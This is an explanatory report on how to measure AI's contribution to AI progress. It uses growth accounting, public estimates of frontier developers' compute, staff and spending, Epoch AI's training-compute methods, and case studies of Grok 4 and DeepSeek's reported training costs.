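# Public data on frontier AI developers' compute, spending and staff, and what is missing for measuring AI's contribution to AI progress

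## What a study of AI's contribution to AI progress has to measure

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees use AI systems to write code, run experiments and analyze results, so AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Outsiders can't easily tell how large that part is, because the companies have also been buying more chips and hiring more researchers, which would have improved AI on its own. An attribution study tries to divide the growth in AI capability among these causes.

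Developers can make models more capable by using more training compute or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Training compute is the computation in the final run that produces a released model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Its example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better methods had made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an improvement of about 2.5 times a year. In the paper's calibration, capability depends only on the product of efficiency and training compute, so doubling either has the same effect. This product is usually called "effective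 compute", and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats it as the core input to AI development.

Better methods come from research, which depends on researchers, compute to test their ideas, and, recently, AI assistance. Running the AI models that assist them also takes compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore does not follow the common practice of using "compute" to mean only training compute, though it leaves a full account of compute's roles to later work.

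### The growth-accounting equation

Economists met the same problem in national economies. Output rises because a country has more machines, more workers and better technology, and only the machines and workers are easy to count. Growth accounting, which goes back to the economist Robert Solow, subtracts what the machines and workers explain and treats the remainder as technology. For AI research the equation looks like this:

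> growth of algorithmic efficiency = r × [a × growth of research compute + (1 − a) × growth of research staff] + m + u

All growth rates here are yearly changes in natural logarithms, so they can be added. Doubling in a year is a growth rate of 0.69, and tripling is 1.10. Research compute is all the compute a developer uses to develop models, including final training runs, experiments, data generation and models it never releases. Research staff are the employees whose main work is developing models or the methods and systems for training them.

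The symbol r stands for the returns to research, the percentage by which efficiency grows for each percent of growth in research effort. It comes from a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 and that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply to software:

> growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is efficiency, I is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ falls below one when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β is positive when ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side does not change, so the effect of growing input must exactly offset the effect of harder ideas, which means λ × growth of I = β × growth of A. Dividing by β gives growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of I, and r is λ/β. This step depends on steady growth, which Cunningham and colleagues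 do not expect to hold if AI assistance starts to speed research up substantially, the case researchers want to detect.

The weight a, between zero and one, is the importance of compute relative to staff. Nobody can observe it directly, but Cunningham and colleagues show that if a developer minimizes its costs, each input's weight equals its share of research spending. Such a developer shifts money between salaries and chips until an extra dollar spent on either would produce the same amount of research. If such a developer spends 60% of its research budget on compute, a is 0.6.

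A single fixed weight, though, is exact only if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, which measures how easily one can replace the other, equals one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of four developers. They got 2.58 when they used raw compute as the input, which would mean compute and labor are easy to swap. When they instead used the number of near-frontier-size experiments, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the two are nearly impossible to swap. Both estimates come from the same small dataset, and they cannot both be right.

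The term m is the contribution of AI assistance, in the same units of yearly growth. The term u is everything else, including better training data, ideas from other companies' papers, more able researchers, and luck.

This equation counts internal use in m, so research compute has to exclude it. Internal use means a developer's staff and automated systems running the developer's own models to do its work. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as an input to research, alongside staff and experimental compute. Either convention works as long as the study counts no chip-hour twice. But OpenAI, in a statement they quote, gave its internal coding inference (the running of trained models) as a share of its research compute, so a study that used the company's total for research compute would first have to separate out that inference.

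### Why AI's contribution is usually a residual

A study can estimate both the bracket and the growth of efficiency, but it rarely has a measurement of m. So it subtracts r times the bracket from the growth of efficiency, which leaves the residual, m + u. *Total Factor Productivity*, an essay on the same technique in economics, describes productivity growth of this kind as a "measure of our ignorance" with ample room for measurement error.

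If a study underestimates the growth of research compute by e, it subtracts r × a × e too little, and the residual is too large by that amount. Anyone who takes the residual for AI's contribution will then credit AI with progress that came from extra chips. Overestimating compute growth makes the residual too small and can hide a real contribution from AI. Errors in staff growth affect the residual in the same way, with 1 − a in place of a.

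A study also has to estimate r from years when AI help was negligible. If it instead divides efficiency growth by input growth in, say, 2026 and calls the result r, then r times the bracket accounts for all of that year's progress, and the study will attribute none of it to AI, however much AI contributed. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labor before 2025, which they call very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. That leaves few usable years, and in most of them the companies were small.

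Algorithmic efficiency, on the left side of the equation, is itself a residual. Researchers measure a model's capability, estimate its training compute, and attribute whatever compute doesn't explain to better methods. So if they underestimate the growth in training compute by e, they overestimate the growth in efficiency by e. If the study also derives research compute from training compute, as Whitfill and Wu do, both inputs share this error. The study then subtracts too little for research compute, and its own residual is too large by (1 + r × a) × e.

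*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how imprecise such a split can be. It reports an experiment in which people used language models for consulting, data-analysis and management tasks, and it divides the gains from newer models into a part due to training compute and a remainder, which it likens to the Solow residual. The overall improvement over time was statistically significant, but the compute part was not (p of about 0.31). The remainder, which also includes users getting better at using the models, is therefore just as uncertain.

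Efficiency may also depend on the scale of training. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A developer that trains at a larger scale will therefore show a gain in "algorithmic" efficiency even without a new idea. Some of the progress that the equation attributes to research, or to AI, may come from scale.

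A study can estimate m directly by asking researchers how much faster they work with AI tools, or by running trials with and without the tools. Cunningham and colleagues add a method based on spending. They treat the effective amount of AI labor as inference compute × capability^γ, where γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. The percentage gain in research effort from one percent more capability then equals γ times the share of the research budget spent on inference for research. They found no public data on that share. A direct estimate would separate m from u, which the residual cannot do, but the spending method, like the residual, needs figures from the companies' internal accounts.

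### The series an ideal study would have

| Series | Unit | Broken down by | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | FLOP, or chip-hours by chip type | Final training runs, experiments, data generation, unreleased models | Quarterly |
| Prices paid | Dollars per chip-hour; total pay per researcher | Chip type and contract; seniority | Quarterly for compute, yearly for pay |
| Research staff | Full-time equivalents | Research, engineering and other functions; seniority | Quarterly |
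| Internal use | FLOP, or chip-hours | Coding, running experiments, evaluation | Monthly |
| Output | Training compute needed for a fixed level of capability | Small and large training runs | At each major release, and at least twice a year |

How often each quantity should be measured depends on how many observations are needed and how fast the quantity can change. Calculating a growth rate takes two observations, and detecting a change in it takes three. With yearly figures, a speed-up that began in January would show at the end of that year at the earliest, and a careful analyst would want another year of data to check that it wasn't temporary. Internal use needs the most frequent measurement because developers can expand it in weeks, without building or hiring anything. Pay can be measured less often because it changes more slowly.

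Chan and colleagues think frontier developers likely already track their compute meticulously, to manage costs and plan infrastructure, and note that personnel departments keep counts of staff by role. The companies would still have to sort out which jobs on a cluster were experiments, and which employees do research rather than build products on top of finished models. Chan and colleagues rate data on compute by use as highly sensitive, because competitors would learn from it both a company's resources and its research productivity.

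### Stocks, flows and dollars

Public figures on AI companies come in units that can't be directly compared or combined. A count of chips is a stock, the amount that exists on a given day. Analysts often express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Research uses a flow, the computation those chips perform over a year. If a developer doubles its chips in December, it did the first eleven months of that year's research with the old number. Headcount is also a stock, and the corresponding flow is researcher-years. Capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centers, is a flow of dollars that adds to the stock of chips, sometimes long after the payment.

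Confusing stocks with flows is harmless when everything grows at a steady pace, because both then grow at the same rate. It causes errors when growth speeds up or slows down, or when a study uses a year-end chip count (a stock) for one year and a cloud bill (a flow) for the next because those were the figures available.

Growth in spending equals growth in prices plus growth in quantities, so a study that has only spending data must remove the price part. If a developer's compute bill triples while the price of a FLOP falls by 30%, it has bought 4.3 times as much computation. If its wage bill doubles while average pay rises by a quarter, it has 1.6 times as many researchers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no ready-made price index fits AI research, because compute prices fall rapidly and wages do not. Even the corrected number is doubtful for staff because, as Erdil and colleagues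 warn, the newest researcher a field hires may be less productive than the average one. Effective labor, which weights researchers by their productivity, can therefore grow more slowly than headcount. It can also grow faster than headcount if the higher pay went to better researchers.

### Why growth rates matter more than levels

The equation contains growth rates, which are unaffected by an error that stays the same in percentage terms every year. If an estimate of research compute is always 30% too low, each year's figure is 0.7 of the true one, and the 0.7 cancels when the study divides one year's figure by another's, so the growth rate is exactly right. But if the estimate is 30% too low one year and 10% too low the next, the measured growth factor is 29% too high (0.9 divided by 0.7), and that error carries over into the residual.

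Whitfill and Wu's dataset relies on proportions staying constant over time. Their headcounts, from the commercial database PitchBook, do not separate researchers from operations and product staff, which does not distort growth estimates as long as the proportion of researchers stays the same. For research compute, they used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to four companies and eleven years. They call research compute the coarsest of their variables. Estimates of its growth depend heavily on whether the ratio stayed constant, and hardly at all on whether one third is correct. There is good reason to doubt that either the ratio or the proportion of researchers stayed constant as small laboratories became companies with mass-market products.

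Spending levels still matter because they determine the weight a, compute's share of research spending. A developer that spends $6 billion on research compute and $4 billion on research staff has an a of 0.6, but an estimate that puts compute spending 30% too low gives 0.51. This error matters more when compute and staff grow at very different rates. If both triple in a year, any weight gives the same result, but if compute triples while staff barely grow, the result depends heavily on the weight.

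### Who publishes what

No one publishes the full set of data series for any frontier developer. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, comes closest with its free public databases on models, chips and data centers. It added one on AI companies in 2025 (*Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub*). Much of the company data comes from developers' statements and press reports, so when Epoch AI and a newspaper agree, they may be relying on the same source.

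| Publisher | What it offers | Main limit for attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Occasional statements on staff, spending and internal use; financial statements for some companies and years | Irregular; many stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024, according to Chan and colleagues |
| Regulators | Rules such as the EU AI Act, which requires some disclosure of compute for the systems it covers | Partial coverage |
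| Epoch AI | Estimates of training compute by model, chip sales, chip owners and users, data centers, company finances and staff, and a capability index | Estimates, some with wide ranges; staff counts not consistent across companies |
| The press | Leaked or insider figures on spending, revenue and the split of compute | Single figures for single years, often from unnamed sources |

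## Estimating the training compute of a single model: Grok 4 and Epoch AI's model database

Researchers need a model's training compute to calculate algorithmic efficiency, but most frontier developers don't publish it. Outsiders have to estimate it from what a developer has said about the model, the chips or the price. Epoch AI keeps what it calls the largest public collection of such estimates, a database of more than 3,500 models going back to 1950. Its staff use the developer's figure if one has been published, and otherwise use one of three methods, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes.

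### Counting operations

The simplest method needs only the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the number of training tokens (the words and pieces of words that the model processes in training):

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the forward pass produces a prediction by multiplying each parameter by an input and adding the result to a sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much, so the total is about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. If a developer trains on its data twice, every token counts twice. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count, so a leaked total parameter count is of little use without the active share.

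Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has both counts, because it doesn't require a guess about how well the chips performed.

### Counting chip time

The second method starts from the hardware:

> training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × training time

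Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other.

Epoch AI's worked example is iGPT-L, one version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI reported that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. A V100 can do at most 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With 30% utilization:

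> 2,500 × 86,400 s × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI supplied the chip type and the number of chip-days, and Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit number format and 30% utilization. If utilization had been 50%, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. The number format can matter more than utilization. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported training for a week on one V100 but didn't report the format, and Epoch AI thinks the choice of format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

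Newer chips can also perform 8-bit operations, at a higher peak speed than 16-bit ones. Epoch AI counts both kinds equally, so a developer's recorded compute can rise when it switches to 8-bit training, even if it has no more chips.

### Inferring compute from performance or price

If a developer gives no details of a model or its hardware, analysts can estimate the model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question, and takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch's researchers left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2,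 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

The benchmark method can't separate gains from compute from gains from better methods, because it assumes that the unknown model gets as much capability out of its compute as the models used to fit the curve. If the developer had found better methods, the compute estimate would be too high, and a study that used it to calculate algorithmic efficiency would find almost no improvement. Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any analysis of benchmarks against compute, and labels them in its database so that users can. Epoch AI also doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute to produce each answer.

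Epoch AI also estimates training compute from statements about cost. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI converts this into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and records 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in its database.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run.

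xAI trained the model in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the launch announcement, gives relative amounts of compute but no total.

| Input | In xAI's announcement | In Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs | Assumes H100s |
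| Training time | Absent | 246 million H100-hours, scaled up from Grok 3 by assumption |
| Parameters and tokens | Absent | Not needed for this method |
| Reinforcement learning | "At pretraining scale", with over ten times more compute than before | No separate figure |

The scale-up from Grok 3 is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3 and assumed how much more training xAI had done for Grok 4, while warning that xAI's statements "are often vague". R&D World reported that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, claimed "100 times more training than Grok 2" at the launch. Epoch AI estimates Grok 2's training compute at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so Musk's claim, taken literally, would put Grok 4 at 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the published estimate.

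It's also unclear what "at pretraining scale" means. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, but this ratio doesn't give the amount either. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, only 8% below its estimate for Grok 4. This is hard to reconcile with a reinforcement learning stage as large as pretraining, unless xAI pretrained Grok 4 with much less compute than Grok 3, or meant chip time rather than FLOP.

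An hour of chip time generally yields fewer FLOP in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model has to generate its answers one token at a time, and chips run far below their peak speed while generating text. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilization for pretraining on the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix.

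Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers for 246 million hours, H100s would do 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's two figures for Grok 4 therefore imply a utilization of 57%, which is above its own typical range. If xAI used 8-bit numbers, for which Denain and Wu put the H800's peak at about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, it would need only 37%. With 16-bit numbers, the same chip-hours give very different totals depending on how xAI used them:

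| Assumed use of the 246 million H100-hours | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| All at 57% utilization | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| All at 40% | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Half the hours on pretraining at 40%, half on reinforcement learning at 10% | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Equal FLOP in both stages, at 40% and 10% | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The highest total is 3.6 times the lowest, and that range doesn't include any uncertainty about the chip-hours. Epoch AI's cost estimate of $490 million doesn't help determine which total is right, because it is the same chip-hours multiplied by a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour.

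Epoch AI's documentation is also not entirely clear about where to record the compute used for reinforcement learning. The database has one column for training compute and another for fine-tuning compute, which includes any distinct phase that starts from a pretrained model. Reinforcement learning fits that description. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until about September 2024 used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for later stages. The choice of column hardly mattered for those models, but it matters a great deal for a model like Grok 4. The same article points out a similar problem with synthetic data. If a large model writes the training text for a small one, it isn't obvious whether the large model's training compute belongs in the small one's total.

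### How reliable the estimates are

Epoch AI grades each entry by its uncertainty, stated as a 90% interval. Comparing two models combines their errors. The last column below shows the resulting interval for the growth between two models of the same grade, assuming their errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Grade | Error in one estimate | Typical basis | Error in growth between two models |
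|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Up to 3 times | Reported details, or only utilization assumed | Up to 4.7 times |
| Likely | Up to 10 times | Several ambiguous details | Up to 26 times |
| Speculative | Up to 31 times | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and time | Up to 130 times |

If training compute grew fivefold between two models whose compute estimates Epoch AI labels "Confident", the database could show anything from 1.1-fold to 24-fold growth. The errors partly cancel when Epoch AI makes the same wrong assumption about both models.

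The grades are also crude. Each describes the least certain of three values (training compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than its grade implies. Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the hardware details came from secondhand reports. Taken literally, that grade means GPT-4's training compute, estimated at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, could be anything from 7 × 10^23 (about twice GPT-3's) to 6.5 × 10^26 (more than Grok 4's), though few analysts would take either end seriously.

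The inconsistency between Epoch AI's own figures for GPT-4.5 is a better sign of the real uncertainty. The benchmark method gave 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 put the cost of pretraining GPT-4.5 at around $200 million. At the compute per dollar Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, that would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, three times as much. Differences in chip prices could explain part of the gap.

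### Growth of four to five times a year

Errors in individual estimates matter less in a trend over many models. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI concluded that training compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year.

| Models | Period, ending May 2024 | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | From 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Notable models | From February 2022 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |
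| Frontier models | From 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest language models | From mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| OpenAI's largest | From August 2017 | 5× | 3–10× |
| Google DeepMind's largest | From July 2012 | 5× | 4–6× |
| Meta's largest | From July 2015 | 7× | 5–10× |

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those that were in the top 10 by training compute when they were released. "Notable" models are a broader group that includes highly cited and widely used models.

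The long-run growth rate is fairly consistent across these groups. But an attribution study looking for a recent acceleration needs growth rates for particular years, and the data give only imprecise estimates of those. In the second row, which covers a little more than two years, growth could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. It doesn't give the date of the underlying fit. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run at the time of the update, so the figure can't include any larger run from the sixteen months after Grok 4's release in July 2025.

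### The missing models of 2026

As of November 2026, no one appears to have published an estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released that year, apart from guesses on internet forums. Epoch AI added ten entries to *Data Insights*, its series of short analyses, between mid-September and mid-November. One ranks GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol by capability, but none estimates any model's training compute. Without such estimates, analysts can measure what these models can do, but they can't separate the contribution of better methods from that of larger training runs.

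Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP is weaker evidence of a gap. It has no models from 2026, but it also lacks Grok 4, so Epoch AI has probably not maintained it since mid-2025. The list does show which developers' training compute had already become hard to estimate by then. Of its 33 models, 19 come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None of those 19 has an estimate that Epoch AI labels "high-precision", and eight, all from OpenAI or Google, have no numerical estimate. The nine high-precision estimates are for models from xAI, Meta, Nvidia, Inflection, ByteDance, Z.ai and Huawei.

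A trend fitted to such data describes the developers that publish their models or talk about their hardware. A model with no compute estimate can't enter the top ten, so if OpenAI and Google are doing the largest runs, smaller ones take their places and the measured growth rate is too low. If instead they have moved to smaller runs while xAI keeps announcing big ones, the measured rate is too high. A few models can change the rate noticeably. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018 if two of Google DeepMind's Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are excluded, and 3.3 times a year if they are included.

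If the training compute of the largest run kept growing fivefold each year, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, more than eight times Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI earlier projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The public figures don't show whether developers kept to these trends without disclosing it or growth stalled.

### Using the series in an attribution study

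The database gives usable estimates of training compute for models released up to about 2024 that have published parameters and data or well-documented hardware. A study can use these estimates to calculate algorithmic efficiency if it takes capability and compute from the same models. The most capable models are often not the largest. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. Their compute therefore grew by at most 1.6 times a year, while the compute of the largest runs grew 5 times a year. A study that combined each year's best benchmark score with each year's largest run would overstate compute growth by a factor of about three a year and understate efficiency growth by the same factor.

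The training compute series is a poor substitute for data on research compute, because final training runs account for only a minority of research compute and the rest can move in the opposite direction. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose. Calculating research compute as a fixed multiple of training compute, as Whitfill and Wu did for earlier years, would have shown a fall in research compute.

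## DeepSeek's reported training cost and what it left out

DeepSeek is a developer in Hangzhou, China, that grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released a language model, DeepSeek-V3, and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and investors sold off technology stocks. According to CTV News, they feared that companies such as Nvidia would lose their dominance. The reported figure covers only one training run, but many people compared it with other companies' total spending. Much of the argument since then has been about whether DeepSeek reported the figure honestly, and the evidence suggests that it did.

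### How DeepSeek got to $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip time for each stage of training and multiplies it by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H800.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
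| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek measured the GPU-hours but assumed the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. At the rental prices Denain and Wu use, $1.50 to $3.00, the same run would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

Outsiders can check the hours against the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

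> 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing that total by the pretraining hours gives 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, or about 23% of the H800's peak speed for the 8-bit numbers DeepSeek used in much of the training, which is an ordinary utilization. If DeepSeek had used five times as many hours, its chips would have run at less than 5% of their peak, which would be strange for a company that describes its hardware optimizations at length. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own scaling formulas and gets a similar result, 2.5 million hours. Neither check would detect a false token count, because DeepSeek hasn't published its training data.

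Other developers have reported runs of this size. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and about 1.4 million for Olmo 3.1, a smaller open model.

DeepSeek states that its $5.6 million total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one component of a model to measure how much it contributes.) V3 relies on two designs already tested in DeepSeek-V2, one to reduce the memory needed to run the model and one to make training cheaper. V2's final training run took about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or 30% of V3's compute, and the total does not include it.

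The total also excludes salaries and the cost of training the R1-type model that DeepSeek used as a teacher for V3. DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability from that model to V3 during post-training, which helps explain how post-training could noticeably improve V3 in only 5,000 GPU hours.

### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, gave no training cost. The company supplied one in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a first version, and for about 80 more hours to train R1 itself. Generating example answers for fine-tuning took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 per chip-hour.

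This is only the cost of turning V3's base model into a reasoning model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that this cost is in addition to the roughly $6 million for the base model. Together they come to 2.9 million chip-hours and $5.9 million, but that sum leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments with the method on a 30-billion-parameter model. Those experiments used older A100 chips, and DeepSeek doesn't report their hours.

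The number is believable for what it covers. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a similar stage for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from another Chinese developer. That stage took three weeks on 512 H800s (about 258,000 chip-hours) and cost $0.53 million.

DeepSeek may also have trained on useful text written by other companies' models. If so, it benefited from compute that would not appear in any account of its own spending. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, thinks some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web text used to train V3 would have included AI-generated material.

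### Estimates of DeepSeek's chips and spending

SemiAnalysis also produced the most detailed estimate of DeepSeek's total hardware. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put it at around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They don't break down the other 30,000, though they mention large orders for the H20, a version Nvidia made to comply with export rules. They warn that this is not the same as 50,000 H100s, so it would be a mistake to record it in a dataset as 50,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, and the two companies use them for trading and serving customers as well as for research.

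Patel and colleagues estimate that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, and operating them another $944 million over an unstated period. Elsewhere in the article they are "confident" only that DeepSeek's hardware spending exceeded $500 million, which is less than a third of their server estimate.

Their evidence is hard to judge. They write "we believe" and refer readers to a model of chip shipments that their firm sells. They also argue in the article that cheaper models will increase demand for chips, and a large stock of chips at DeepSeek fits that argument. DeepSeek has the opposite interest, because a low figure advertises its engineering and a full inventory could raise questions about export controls. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that other estimates for V3 run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, a range so wide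 that the estimates probably don't measure the same thing.

Patel and colleagues call the $6 million headline "wrong", but their numbers are compatible with DeepSeek's, because a company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them. They do seem to disagree with DeepSeek about R1. They claimed that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of its first paper because the number would have shown that it had more chips than people thought. DeepSeek later reported using 512 chips for R1, a quarter of the number it used for V3. That counts against their claim, unless the experiments and failed runs were much bigger than the final run.

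### Turning a stock of chips into a yearly cost

A stock of chips worth $1.6 billion and a run that cost $5.6 million are different kinds of quantity. To compare them, an analyst first has to convert the stock into a cost per year:

> yearly cost = purchase price ÷ useful life + power + staff

The table below does this for three possible chip stocks. It assumes that servers last four years and cost $32,000 per chip, which is Patel and colleagues' figure of $1.6 billion divided by their figure of 50,000 chips. It also assumes that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 people, and the table assumes average pay of $300,000. The lifetime, power and pay figures are only illustrative.

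| Assumed stock | Servers, per year | Power | Staff | Total | Multiple of the V3 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 2,048 chips used for V3 | $16 million | $2 million | $45 million | $63 million | 11 |
| $500 million of hardware (about 15,600 chips) | $125 million | $15 million | $45 million | $185 million | 33 |
| $1.6 billion of hardware (50,000 chips) | $400 million | $49 million | $45 million | $494 million | 89 |

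The first row assumes that DeepSeek owned only the cluster it described, so it doesn't depend on estimates of hidden chips. Even then, running the company for a year would have cost about eleven times the reported figure, mostly because of salaries. The V3 run would have occupied that cluster for only 57 days. With 50,000 chips, it would have used 0.6% of that year's available chip-hours.

The third row is the least certain. It may be too high, because it includes a full year's cost for the whole stock, even if High-Flyer used some chips for trading or some arrived late. But $49 million for power may be too low for operating costs. If Patel and colleagues' $944 million covers four years, operation costs $236 million a year and the total rises to $681 million. Chip prices could also be higher. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives about $450,000 for a server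 with eight H200s, a newer Hopper chip, or $56,000 per chip.

The $6 million does include the cost of owning the hardware, contrary to one of Patel and colleagues' criticisms. By the same arithmetic, servers and power in the first row cost about $1 per chip-hour if the chips are never idle. A rental price of $2 covers that and leaves about $1 for idle time and networking. The large omissions are the costs of research and staff.

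### What DeepSeek's later disclosures settled

The *Nature* paper settled R1's final cost. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* noted that DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time, in the paper's supplementary material, that it owned A100s. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s before the export restrictions took effect, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in that being true. None of this established how many chips DeepSeek had.

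DeepSeek's April 2026 preview of its next flagship, V4, added to the uncertainty. Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, said DeepSeek used its chips for some of the training. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reported that DeepSeek acknowledged using Nvidia chips but did not say whether they fell under export bans. Later that year, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. That suggests Huawei's part in training V4 was small.

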